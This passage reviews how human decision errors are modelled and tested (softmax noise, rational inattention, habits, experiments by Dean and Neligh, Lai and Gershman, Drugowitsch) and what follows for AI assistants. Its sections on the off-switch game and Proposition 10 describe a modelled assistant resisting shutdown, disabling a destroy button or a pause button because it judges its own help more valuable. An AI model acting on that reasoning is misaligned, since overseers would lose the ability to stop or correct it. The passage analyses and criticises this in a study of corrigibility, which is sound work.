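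*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most current agents work from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the final result. By then, the user can no longer stop an irreversible step.

Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. An assistant would make this mistake if it concluded from a long run of approvals that its user was happy for it to delete files.

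### The off-switch game

An off switch reverses the usual confirmation request, because the person steps in to stop something the machine intends to do. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot whose goal is to serve a human would leave the switch working. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its value to the human, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

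A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones, so it is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Human error weakens this result. Suppose the action is worth either 1 or −1, and the robot is 90% sure that it is worth 1. Acting at once gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting for the human's decision gives 0.9(1 − e) − 0.1e = 0.9 − e. The robot should wait only if e is below 10%, its own chance of being wrong. A softmax human errs 4.7% of the time with β = 3 and 27% with β = 1, so the robot would wait only for the human with β = 3.

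Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C here is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, were switching it off. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision depends on U.

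Their example of a case where the robot should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a large red off switch. Making the robot less certain would strengthen its reason to defer. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful, while one that is too certain and knows that the human errs has little reason to allow the switch.

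The conclusion changes if the human is economising on attention. Suppose they share the robot's initial belief about U and have the best default. Without using any information, they could always make the choice that is better on average, as the robot would without them. They depart from that choice only when the gain outweighs the effort of using information. Apart from any delay, the robot therefore never does worse by waiting, just as with a rational human. This argument is new, and it fails for the ordinary softmax human, whose default gives both options equal weight and so leads them to press the switch by accident.

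A press of the off switch also means different things under the two models. In the example where 10% of actions are bad, both humans err 4.7% of the time at β = 3, so waiting is worth 0.85 under either model. But when the human with random errors presses the switch, the action is bad only 69% of the time, because accidental presses during good actions are fairly common. When the human with limited capacity presses it, the action is bad 95% of the time, because they let the robot continue by default and a press means they noticed something. The robot learns less when this human doesn't press, since 4.7% of the actions they allow are bad, compared with 0.6% for the human with random errors.

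A toddler has no suitable default for supervising a car, and an adult may have formed their default with an older and more reliable machine. The guarantee doesn't hold in either case, and it doesn't cover habits either. If someone presses the switch whenever the robot makes a certain noise, and the noise has nothing to do with U, the press is as uninformative as lightning. Because the game has only one round, the robot can't distinguish a habit from a slip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions and mistaken models of the human to later work.

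### Pause and destroy buttons

In Proposition 10, Heitzig and Potham give their assistant control over two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A person has y bits of power while the assistant is helping them and only x bits otherwise. The choice of whether to pause the assistant adds one bit, and the choice of whether to destroy it adds another. The assistant assumes that, if the buttons work, the person will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q at every step.

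For most values of these parameters, the assistant disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working, because destruction ends its help permanently and a pause doesn't. In a simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant enabled the pause button if p was below about 1/11. The button adds one bit and a pause removes ten, so the break-even point is near one pause in ten. Under the paper's approximation for large x and y, the assistant would leave the destroy button working only if q was below about one in a thousand.

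The thresholds depend on a questionable step in the proof, which weights power y as y^α, with α negative. The paper's own objective implies a weighting of 2^(αy), which penalises low power much more. With the second weighting and α = −1, the threshold for the pause button falls from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,000, so an assistant that thought itself this helpful would disable the button for almost anyone who might use it.

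The press rates p and q are also fixed, regardless of what the person wants or whether the assistant is doing harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never strictly prefers to wait for a human whose choices are random in this way. Proposition 10 adds the two bits on the assumption that the person fully controls both buttons, but its predictions treat the presses as chance events.

Treating a press as a considered act would change this in two ways. First, it would lower q. If people press the button only by accident, making it larger or better guarded would make presses rarer, and someone who leaves it alone by default would hardly ever press it. The assistant might then leave the button working.

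The second is to let a press count as evidence about x and y. Lowering q is not enough for a person who has good reason to press, because the assistant objects to the person losing y − x bits of power, and a deliberate press causes the same loss. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from a press that its plan was probably bad, but the assistant in Proposition 10 learns nothing because it never doubts that it is helping. If it took a press as a sign that it had overestimated y, it would have less reason to resist the people most likely to want it removed.

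### Acting on an unverified error model

One reply to all these results is that an assistant should not override people based on an error model it can't verify. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" in the assistant's world model, particularly about human behaviour. An assistant that assumes people press buttons carelessly has an excuse to ignore them, and once it disables a button, it no longer sees presses that could prove the assumption wrong.

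The robot can also lose more from one mistake about β than from the other. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game is 80% sure that its action is worth 1 rather than −1. If it assumes that β is 1 when it is really 3, it acts at once and gets 0.60 on average instead of 0.75. If it assumes that β is 3 when it is really 1, it waits and gets 0.53 instead of 0.60. In this example, it loses about twice as much by underestimating β as by overestimating it. Other numbers could reverse the comparison, but the result would still depend on the robot's confidence in its action being accurate, which it may not be.

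The toddler example shows that the reply must allow exceptions. But the case for ignoring a toddler comes from what everyone knows about toddlers, and the parents can still stop the car. An assistant has much weaker grounds for ignoring an adult if it has only inferred from a few odd presses that the adult is unreliable.

Designers can often deal with accidental presses without disabling anything. A pause is easy to undo, so the assistant can obey at once and let the person resume. When someone presses the destroy button, the assistant can pause immediately and ask for confirmation. If a person hits the button by accident on 1% of steps, and would confirm by accident 1% of the time, q falls to one in 10,000. By the paper's approximation, that is low enough for the assistant in Proposition 10 to leave the button working, though under the exponential weighting it would need to ask for a second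 confirmation. The request would not stop someone who presses and confirms out of habit, but they could at least still switch the assistant off.

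## What experiments can say about why people choose inconsistently

An assistant can't learn why people press wrong buttons just by counting the errors. Suppose many people each press once on a four-button panel, and 87% press the right one. They may all slip at random with β = 3, or 87% may have a good habit and 13% a bad one. Each person may also be limiting their attention because every nat of information lowers their utility by 1/3, or using all of a 1.24-bit capacity. All four explanations predict the same frequencies.

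Psychologists face the same ambiguity when they fit β to data. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning under uncertainty changes with age, notes that researchers have traditionally treated β as a measure of exploration. It can also measure noise in decisions, and the two interpretations are sometimes hard to tell apart.

### What behaviour alone cannot show

The problem is worse when the observer doesn't know what people want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases, and turns any reward function into a policy. They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing.

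Every possible reward function is compatible with a person's policy. The proof takes one line, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. Someone who presses the kettle button every morning may want the kettle on, or may want something else and press the button regardless. Whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, the loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some compatible reward function.

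Scientists often deal with such problems by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Some absurd explanations are very short by this measure, such as that the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway, or that they want to do exactly what they do at each moment. Both need little more than a description of the policy, while a realistic account must also specify the person's goals and biases.

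Reversing both the planner and the reward is another short change that leaves behaviour the same. In the softmax rule, exp(β·U) = exp((−β)·(−U)), so a person with β = 3 who values the kettle at 1 behaves exactly like a person with β = −3 who values it at −1. The second person dislikes the kettle and is bad at avoiding it. Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't justify them.

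The argument about simplicity is less conclusive than the proof about rewards. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and argue only that reasonable languages would not have this property. They also observe that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, which suggests people share normative assumptions that a machine could use.

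Another reply is that biases could result from making the best use of limited computation, so we could infer the planner from a theory of those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They add that this approach would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

Laboratory experiments avoid much of the problem because the experimenter sets the rewards. The planner is then the main unknown, and the experimenter can change the task to see how choices change. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) develops a test of whether any cost of information could explain a person's choices across several tasks. It also shows that such costs can be inferred from choices only within limits.

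### Changes that separate the models

The table shows how each model responds to five changes, starting from a four-button panel with equally common goals and 87% success.

| Change | Random error, fixed β | Habit (BPD) | Information price | Information budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all payoffs | Fewer errors | Fewer bad habits among people who learn at the new payoffs | Fewer errors | No change |
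| Make some goals rarer | No change for any goal | More errors on rare goals, spread evenly | More errors on rare goals, mostly on common buttons | As with a price |
| Add goals, each with its own button | More errors, same β | More errors | More errors, same β | More errors, different β |
| Repeat the same case | Same answer 76% of the time | Same answer every time | Same answer 76% of the time | Same answer 76% of the time |
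| Shorten the time | No prediction; if β falls, errors spread evenly | No change | Errors lean towards common buttons if goals differ in frequency | As with a price |

Raising the stakes can rule out a fixed limit on how much information people process, but it can't separate random error from a penalty on each bit processed, because both give the same formula when the default choice probabilities are equal. Separating them requires goals that differ in frequency, so that the default probabilities become unequal and the penalty makes errors lean toward the options with higher default probabilities.

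How often a goal comes up also affects habits, because J gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose β is 3, J is the average payoff of a press, and each person has one fixed response to each goal. A person then has a 60% chance of having the right habit for a goal that comes up on half of all days, but a 28% chance for a goal that comes up on 5% of days. Under the BPD, the wrong habits for the rare goal are all equally likely, whereas under either capacity model most of the wrong presses go to the buttons for common goals.

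The capacity formula predicts no change when an experimenter doubles the number of images people must respond to, as long as the new images use the existing keys in the same proportions. The formula measures only the information needed to pick a key, not the effort of remembering which image goes with which key.

### Raising the stakes

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, varied the stakes in a task where anyone could avoid errors with enough effort. Their participants, students in New York, saw a screen with 100 balls and had to judge whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so they could count the balls, though very few did. They had to stay until everyone had finished, so they couldn't leave early by hurrying. Dean and Neligh paid them in points that each added one percentage point to their chance of winning $40. In standard decision theory,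 the value of such points is proportional to their number, which isn't generally true of money.

Fifty-two people made 50 choices at each of four reward levels. The next table compares their accuracy with new calculations from the models, each fitted to the result at 5 points.

| Points for a correct answer | Observed accuracy | Fixed β or price | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
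| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 67% |
| 70 | 73% | Almost 100% | 67% |
| 95 | 75% | Almost 100% | 67% |

Accuracy was significantly higher at 95 points than at 5, so Dean and Neligh reject a fixed budget. But accuracy rose much less with the stakes than a fixed β or a fixed price predicts. The β per point that fits accuracy at 95 points is about a twelfth of the one that fits accuracy at 5. An assistant that fitted its model to the low-stakes choices would therefore have predicted the high-stakes ones better with the rejected fixed budget than with a fixed β or a fixed price.

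But averages can mislead when people differ. Suppose half the participants always guessed and the rest followed the price model, with 84% accuracy at 5 points. Average accuracy would be 67% at 5 points and 75% at the other three reward levels, which is close to what Dean and Neligh observed. Some participants did stay near 50% whatever the reward, while others were almost perfect even at 5 points.

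Comparisons within the same person are therefore more informative. In 66 of 221 such comparisons between two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the price model predicts, and in only 8 it rose significantly faster. The other 147 were consistent with the model. Differences between people can't explain the departures, since each comparison involves only one person. Of all participants, 81% behaved consistently with some cost of information, though not necessarily the one in the standard formula.

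In a separate experiment with 28 people, Dean and Neligh tested whether an extra option can make an existing one more popular, as in the earlier bus timetable example. Participants could take a safe option worth 50 points or a risky one worth slightly more if 51 balls were red and less if 49 were. When 51 were red, they took the risky option 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added an option worth 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise. This made it worth finding out how many balls were red, and the share taking the original risky option when 51 were red rose to 56%, which random error alone can't explain.

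Dean and Neligh also tested whether people stop looking when one answer is usually right, as the price model predicted for confirmation requests. The model predicts that someone who is right 70% of the time when both answers are equally likely will always give the more common answer once it is right on more than 70% of screens.

The 54 participants in this experiment followed the prediction only in part. When one answer was right on 75% of screens, 46% of the people who should have stopped looking gave that answer every time, compared with 10% of those who should have kept looking. When it was right on 85% of screens, the figures were 41% and 14%. In both cases, more than half of the people who should have stopped looking still varied their answers.

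The standard formula also predicts that people are equally accurate whenever the payoffs are the same. But when 23 participants judged whether more than 50 balls were red, their errors clustered near that threshold. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from an even split. For the button panel, this suggests that people will confuse similar labels more often than different ones, even when every wrong press loses the same amount.

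### Common actions and short deadlines

When people respond in a hurry or to something rare, their errors tend towards actions they take often. Lai and Gershman had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one task, one image appeared on 60% of trials and the other two on 20% each. When people made a mistake on a rare image, they pressed the key for the common image more often than the other wrong key, although both had the same chance of a reward. They showed no such preference when the images were equally frequent. The effect was small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rare images.

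In another task, two of the images each had two keys that always gave a reward. One of these keys was also the right key for the third image. People preferred this shared key by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations, even though the alternative gave a reward just as reliably. Using one key for every image requires less attention to the image, so this result supports the capacity models. Neither the ordinary softmax rule nor a softmax over habits with an even base measure predicts this preference.

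Lai and Gershman then compared a two-second deadline with a one-second deadline. With less time, people earned less and their choices depended less on the image. They also pressed the most common key more often for the one image where it was wrong, but didn't make more of the equivalent mistakes on the other images. A general fall in β would have increased all these mistakes.

Among people who took little account of the images, those who relied more on the shared key gained more reward when it became useful for every image (a correlation of 0.79). People who took more account of the images showed no such relationship. One would expect this if favouring a common action is a good use of limited information.

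A motor habit could produce many of the same errors, because the most useful key is also the one that people have pressed most. Raising the stakes would help to distinguish habit from saving effort, since only people who are saving effort should then look more closely. Lai and Gershman kept the average and maximum rewards equal between conditions, so their results don't show whether people do this. They also say the experiment can't distinguish a person's capacity from the effort that person chose to make. The amount of information people used was moderately correlated across tasks (0.43 to 0.57), but lasting differences in motivation would also produce this correlation.

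The evidence on the number of images is weaker. Lai and Gershman reanalysed data from 40 people who had learned the keys for different numbers of images. The preference for common keys increased slightly with more images, but not steadily. They interpret this as people spreading a fixed resource over more images. If they are right, the limit is probably partly on memory, because the formula for a single choice needn't predict any increase.

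Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people puzzles with eight possible answers, only one of which was right. In each of 285 test trials, people had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds to answer, without knowing which. The fitted β rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time. With less time, people fell back on the answers they usually gave, including the most frequent solution and the all-black or all-white pattern.

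Ortega and Stocker compared two versions of the softmax rule on these data. The version with a default had an average error of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for the ordinary version. Because both versions could assign any value to each answer for each puzzle, the advantage of the default came from predicting how choices changed as time ran out. The version with a default may also have benefited from seven extra parameters, which Ortega and Stocker estimated from the same choices.

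These results support a limit on information more than a deliberate saving of effort. People couldn't decide to make less effort on short trials, because they didn't know which trials would be short. The deadline interrupted their search, and an interrupted search will often end on a favourite answer.

### Errors in combining information

Neither the capacity models nor the noise model specifies where errors occur. A person can misread a label, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or press a button they didn't mean to. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) separated these sources of error. Participants saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, about three per second, and judged which of two or three categories the sequence came from. Each pattern was weak evidence, so the best strategy was to add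 up the evidence from all of them.

The researchers reasoned that a slip in pressing the button happens once per trial, however many patterns come before it, while errors in interpreting or adding up the evidence accumulate with every pattern. In the first experiment, with 22 people, variability in choices grew almost in proportion to the number of patterns, which ruled out slips as the main cause.

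Poor eyesight couldn't explain the errors either. It could have caused them only if people couldn't notice tilts of less than about 20 degrees, but the 17 people Drugowitsch and colleagues tested directly could detect tilts of 2.4 degrees. In a model with all three sources of variability, the process of combining evidence accounted for 89% of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second. Slips in choosing a response accounted for only 3% to 6%.

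A third experiment, with 18 people, tested whether the errors were habits. Participants saw each sequence twice without knowing it. A person with a fixed bias should make the same mistake both times, while random errors should differ. About a third of the excess variability came from consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to the latest patterns. The rest varied from one presentation to the next.

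Most errors on this task were independent, as Boltzmann rationality assumes, but they arose when people combined the evidence, not when they pressed a button. Larger buttons would have prevented few of them. Giving people fewer pieces of evidence to combine, or a display that combined the evidence for them, would have helped more.

Drugowitsch and colleagues did not vary the stakes, so it isn't clear whether people could have removed this noise by trying harder. Accuracy didn't improve during the experiment, and people whose choices were noisier in the first half tended to be noisier in the second, which suggests a stable limit. *Computation noise in human learning and decision-making* (Wyart, 2023) describes imprecise inference as a surprisingly large contributor to errors in reward-based choices too.

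Wyart also suspects that people adjust the precision of their thinking to balance accuracy against the amount of neural computation required, according to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results. If that is right, computational noise and limited capacity are not rival explanations, and higher stakes should reduce the noise.

Some noise may even be useful. *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making* (Findling and Wyart, 2024) reports that moderate noise inside artificial neural networks helped them adapt to uncertain conditions without further training. This does not show that human errors have the same benefit.

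People can only economise on attention if they have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments that tested this by asking people to judge the average tilt of several patterns. The experiments varied how visible the patterns were and how much they differed from one another. People allowed for errors caused by faint patterns, but not for errors from combining patterns that disagreed. They were overconfident on those trials and skipped them too rarely when given the option. A person like this may confidently confirm a wrong choice, even if they would answer differently on another day.

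### Models with more than one cause

The experiments provide evidence for several kinds of error, so a model with only one kind will probably mislabel the others. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing each decision strategy both with and without imprecise computation. Otherwise, a researcher may mistake imprecise use of the best strategy for use of a crude rule of thumb.

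A simple combined model of the button panel adds a fixed rate of random presses, ε, to the capacity-limited rule:

P(a) = (1 − ε) · p₀(a)·exp(β·U(a)) / Σ p₀(b)·exp(β·U(b)) + ε/k.

Higher stakes reduce errors from the first term but not the second. With four buttons and ε = 0.08, a person will still be wrong at least 6% of the time, however much is at stake. An uneven default p₀ draws errors towards commonly pressed buttons, while the random presses are spread evenly. If each person's own default stays the same for months, the model also produces persistent errors, which an observer can detect by repeating the same case.

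Lai and Gershman's results suggest that such a model is needed. Most participants earned less than the best possible reward for the amount of information they used, so something other than limited capacity was causing errors. The comparison between capacity models was less conclusive because several fitted almost equally well. Lai and Gershman chose the one that best reproduced the course of learning, which combined a capacity limit with a target level of reward. In that model, a person satisfied with being right 80% of the time may leave some capacity unused. Models with only a simple penalty on information use or only a simple capacity limit don't allow for this.

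Dean and Neligh also had to extend the standard formula to fit their data. In their best models, similar cases are harder to tell apart, and the cost of information rises differently with its amount, so that accuracy responds more slowly to rewards.

More flexible models can still be ambiguous. People who predict the next item in a random sequence often give too much weight to the latest items. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* derives this pattern from the assumption that more precise beliefs take more mental resources to hold. However, people who believe that the world keeps changing should also favour recent evidence, and according to the paper, the two explanations can lead to much the same discounting of older items. An assistant would need to treat the two groups differently, since people who wrongly believe that the world keeps changing would benefit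 from being told that nothing had changed.

### From the laboratory to an assistant

The direction of people's errors is more likely to carry over to everyday use than their size. People under time pressure favoured common actions in both the image task and the puzzles, which were otherwise very different. An assistant can reasonably expect something similar when its user is in a hurry. The fitted values of β and the 0.25 standard deviations are specific to the images, keys and rewards used, so a designer shouldn't copy them into a model of someone at home.

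Laboratory tasks also give habits little time to develop. Dean and Neligh's sessions lasted between 45 and 90 minutes, and Ortega and Stocker's usually lasted between 50 and 130. Lai and Gershman used new images for each task and randomised which keys were right, so that earlier learning wouldn't affect the results. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude the kind of habit someone forms by pressing the same button every morning for a year. Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed a third of errors to consistent biases, but the share may therefore be higher in familiar tasks. The Overcooked recordings have the same limitation, since each game lasted only about three minutes.

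Evidence from experienced people making decisions that matter to them is harder to find, but *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) provides some from professional chess, where a computer can judge the quality of each move. Players made worse moves when they took longer, probably because they spent more time on difficult positions. Among moves that took equally long, those made with more time left on the clock were better. In Lai and Gershman's tasks, people who responded more slowly took more account of the images, but that was a comparison between people. When one person takes unusually long, the choice may be hard, so an assistant should not assume that a slow choice is a careful one.

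An assistant, unlike most of these experimenters, doesn't know which button is right, so it can't calculate an error rate without first deciding which presses were errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies in full to that decision. In practice, the assistant could assume that a press was a mistake if the person undoes it within a few seconds and presses something else. It would then miss errors that nobody notices, including most automatic habits, and count some changes of mind as errors.

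With that assumption, the assistant can look for some of the patterns in the table without experimenting on its user. If the undone presses fall mostly on the buttons the person uses most, random error spread evenly across the buttons is unlikely to be the main cause. If the person repeatedly presses the same wrong button and then makes the same correction, they probably have a habit or have misread a label. Relabelling the button would help distinguish the two. Comparing high-stakes with low-stakes choices is less reliable outside the laboratory, because important choices are often rarer and more difficult.

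An assistant also learns less from repeating a question than Drugowitsch and colleagues did. Their participants didn't know they were seeing the same sequence again, while a person who receives a confirmation request knows what they have just chosen. The person may repeat the answer to be consistent, or approve without reading, as people often do with familiar warnings. The assistant would learn more from the next time the person has the same goal, which on a household panel may be the following morning.
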